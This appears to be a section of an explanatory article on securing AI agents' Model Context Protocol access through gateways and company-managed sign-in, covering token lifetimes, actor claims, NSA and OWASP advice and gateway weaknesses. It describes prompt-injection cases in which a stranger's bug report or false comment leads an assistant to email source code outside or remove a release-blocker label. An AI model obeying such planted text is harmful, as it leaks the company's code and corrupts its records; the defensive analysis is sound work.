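The employee no longer has to connect each service by hand, and she is less likely to link a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Model Context Protocol calls this a "zero-touch setup": the servers she needs are connected when she first logs in. But she also no longer sees the page that listed the access the assistant requested and let her refuse it. If an administrator has enabled the tracker, the repository and mail for her department, her assistant starts with the combination of tools that let a stranger steal code,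 and she may not know it.

The tracker's operator no longer needs to let unknown clients register, and can still narrow or reject any request. However, the operator no longer asks the employee directly and has to rely on her company's identity provider. This requires careful checks, because anyone can run an identity provider and put any email address in an assertion. If the tracker looked up users by email alone, an attacker could open a workspace, register his own identity provider for it, and sign in as the employee. Anthropic, which supports this kind of sign-in in Claude, tells operators to accept only the issuer registered for a customer's workspace and to search for the user only among that workspace's members.

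When an employee leaves, the company can cut off access in one place. This takes effect immediately only for new tokens, although Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes it as immediate. Anthropic warns that access tokens already issued stay valid until they expire. The draft standard's sample token lasts 24 hours. If an employee's assistant got such a token at 10:40 on Friday and she lost her account at 10:45, the assistant could still use the tracker until 10:40 on Saturday. Anthropic mentions one hour as an example of a short lifetime, and the Python SDK's sample server uses five minutes. Claude renews tokens without involving the user, so short lifetimes don't inconvenience her.

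Support for the extension is growing but still limited. When MCP's maintainers declared it stable in June 2026, Okta was the only supported identity provider, and seven companies, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma, had servers that accepted it. Later that month, Okta (2026) listed more than 25 early adopters, among them Cloudflare, Docker and Slack. For other services, a company still needs ordinary OAuth or stored keys.

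### Naming both the user and the agent

A gateway can use company-managed sign-in too, but the employee has to log in to the gateway as well as to her assistant. The identity provider accepts an ID token only from the application it was issued to, so the gateway can't use the assistant's token. The identity assertion then contains the gateway's client ID, and the tracker's log shows that the gateway acted for the employee, but not which assistant made the call.

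How much an investigator can learn from the tracker's log depends on whose identity the call carries:

| Identity in the call | What the log shows if someone deletes a bug report | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's alone | She deleted it | Whether she did it herself or an agent did |
| The agent's alone | The assistant deleted it | Which employee it was working for |
| Both | The assistant deleted it on her behalf | Whose instruction caused it |

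Using the employee's identity alone also makes problems harder to prevent. If the tracker can't distinguish agents from people, it can't apply stricter rules to agents, and its operator can't block a misbehaving assistant without blocking the employee.

OAuth has a field for this purpose, the actor claim. With it, the assertion would include these two lines:

```
"sub": "employee-204",
"act": { "sub": "release-assistant" }
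```

Parecki and colleagues make this field optional and leave it to later standards to define how an identity provider verifies the agent. They warn that a client could combine a genuine user token with an unrelated agent's token and so overstate what that agent may do. They also caution that "authenticated client identity is also not a substitute for actor identity", which is the problem with the gateway's client ID. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a separate draft from March, addresses this gap using the example of a user, Alice, whose agent books a business trip through another company's tool.

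Until such a standard is in use, the gateway's log may be the only record with both names. An investigator can match it to the tracker's log if the gateway passes a correlation ID with each call and the tracker stores the ID.

### What the NSA and OWASP recommend

The US National Security Agency, which advises on protecting government systems, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* in May 2026. The guidance recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. It advises organizations to keep an inventory of their servers with versions and known flaws, scan their networks for unauthorized ones, and send outgoing traffic through a filter. It also calls for isolating each tool, checking its inputs, and separating tools for public data from those for sensitive data.

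Its advice on logs conflicts somewhat with Microsoft's practice of leaving sensitive content out by default. If the assistant emails source code to a stranger, a log with exact parameters shows what was stolen, but someone could then steal the code from the log too. Storing only a hash of the tracker's answer avoids this risk for results. An investigator could still confirm a suspected bug report by hashing it, but could not recover a hidden instruction that the stranger has since deleted.

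OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, has a beta list of ten MCP risks. The right-hand column below, which is not part of OWASP's list, assesses what a gateway could do about each risk.

| OWASP's risk | What a gateway could do |
|---|---|
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Keep them away from the agent, but at the cost of gathering them in one place |
| Permissions that grow over time | Request a narrow token for each server |
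| Tool poisoning | Hold back descriptions that have changed since approval |
| Tampered software components | Little, and the gateway itself may contain one |
| Command injection | Reject some dangerous arguments |
| Prompt injection | Block the resulting call if it breaks a rule |
| Weak authentication and authorization | Require a login for every call that passes through |
| Missing logs | Record every call that passes through |
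| Shadow servers, which run without approval | Nothing, if agents connect to them directly |
| Too much shared context | Remove some data before it reaches a server |

To address missing logs, OWASP recommends keeping detailed, unalterable records of tool calls. Its overview of the ten risks doesn't mention a central gateway.

These sources agree less than the trade press suggests. Dhamsania writes that Microsoft and the NSA independently "converge" on moving identity, scope and audit logging to a layer in front of every server. That is a fair summary of Microsoft's recommendation for remote servers, but Microsoft also puts checks in clients and in the servers themselves. Microsoft's *Announcing Agent Governance Toolkit MCP Extensions for .NET* (May 2026) introduced a preview package that lets developers build policy enforcement into each server.

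The claim doesn't fit the NSA guidance. The NSA assigns most of the work to individual clients, servers and tools. It also lists reverse proxies, which sit in front of servers, as one way to apply its recommendations, along with firewalls and sandboxes. But a gateway that applies rules to tools and arguments is a security proxy that understands MCP, and the NSA describes such proxies as "limited and [...] still maturing". It advises caution in using them, especially with sensitive data.

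### A single point of attack

Someone who takes over a gateway can read the requests and results that pass through it, make calls with the tokens it can obtain, and perhaps change its logs. Johnson (2026) argues in *How Secure Is Your MCP Gateway?* that buyers should ask how far one breach of a platform would spread, how long stolen credentials would keep working, and how quickly anyone would notice.

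These are sensible questions, but Johnson's main evidence is the 2025 Smithery flaw, which arose because Smithery built strangers' code on its own machines. A company's gateway does not need to do that. Johnson also writes for CData, which sells a managed platform that carries many customers' queries, so the argument is against certain designs rather than central services in general.

The compromised LiteLLM release is more relevant here, since LiteLLM makes a gateway. A company that installed the release put tampered software in the place that handles both its agents' calls and their credentials. The proxy flaws in FastMCP, which GitHub and GitLab described in 2026, also show that software between a client and an upstream service can weaken an otherwise secure sign-in.

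Defenders of gateways can reply that without one, a company has dozens of servers, each with its own login code, keys and mistakes. With a single gateway, one team can fix a flaw once. Company-managed sign-in also lets the gateway request short-lived tokens instead of storing a long-lived credential for each service. This reduces what a thief can take, but access is still concentrated in the gateway. The draft standard allows an identity provider to accept a refresh token it issued in place of an ID token, so a thief with an employee's refresh token and the gateway's client credentials could request assertions for every server the employee may use, until the identity provider refused.

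Microsoft also binds tokens to a cryptographic key where it can, so that a copied token is useless without the key. This stops someone who finds a token in a log, but not an intruder who controls the gateway and can use its key. The best protection against such an intruder is a second set of limits at the upstream service. For example, if the tracker never lets this client delete reports, an intruder in the gateway can't delete them either.

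### Calls that bypass the gateway

A gateway has no control over a server that runs on an employee's laptop and exchanges messages directly with her assistant. The network scans that the NSA recommends would also miss the server if it doesn't listen for network connections. Finding it requires software on the laptop, a goal Microsoft has not yet reached for its own inventory. The NSA also advises organizations to prefer a local server for private data. A gateway can still control access to that server if "local" means on the company's own network, but if it means on each laptop, following the advice removes the most sensitive calls from central control.

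Direct connections to remote servers are easier to prevent if the upstream service cooperates. The company could have its identity provider issue assertions for the tracker only to the gateway, and ask the tracker's operator to switch off all other sign-in methods for the company's workspace. The employee's assistant could then reach her work account only through the gateway. This doesn't help with servers that require no login. Anthropic notes that company-managed sign-in never starts with such a server, because the server never refuses a request. To stop those calls, the company would have to block the server's address on its network or in the assistant's settings.

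### An unwanted call that fits the rules

If a stranger's bug report again makes the assistant email the company's code to an outside address, every sign-in check will still succeed, and the gateway will block the email only if a rule covers its contents or recipient. A ban on outside recipients would stop it, but a company whose staff email customers all day couldn't use one.

A gateway does have one advantage over the separate servers, because the tracker's answer and the later email both pass through it. Once an agent has read text written by outsiders, the company could require the employee to confirm any email the agent sends outside the company. Her request to email colleagues about Friday's release would go through without confirmation.

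No such rule helps when the harmful call is a routine one. On Friday afternoon, a stranger comments on bug 418 that the developers have confirmed a fix. The employee asks her assistant to bring the tracker up to date, and the assistant removes the label it added that morning:

```
10:42  employee-204  release-assistant  update_issue  418, add label "release-blocker"
15:17  employee-204  release-assistant  update_issue  418, remove label "release-blocker"
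```

The same rule allows both calls. If her client asks for approval before every edit, as Microsoft's clients do, she can stop the second call, but the assistant will tell her that the bug is fixed. The gateway records the correct user and agent for both calls, but its record doesn't show that a stranger's false statement led to the second change.
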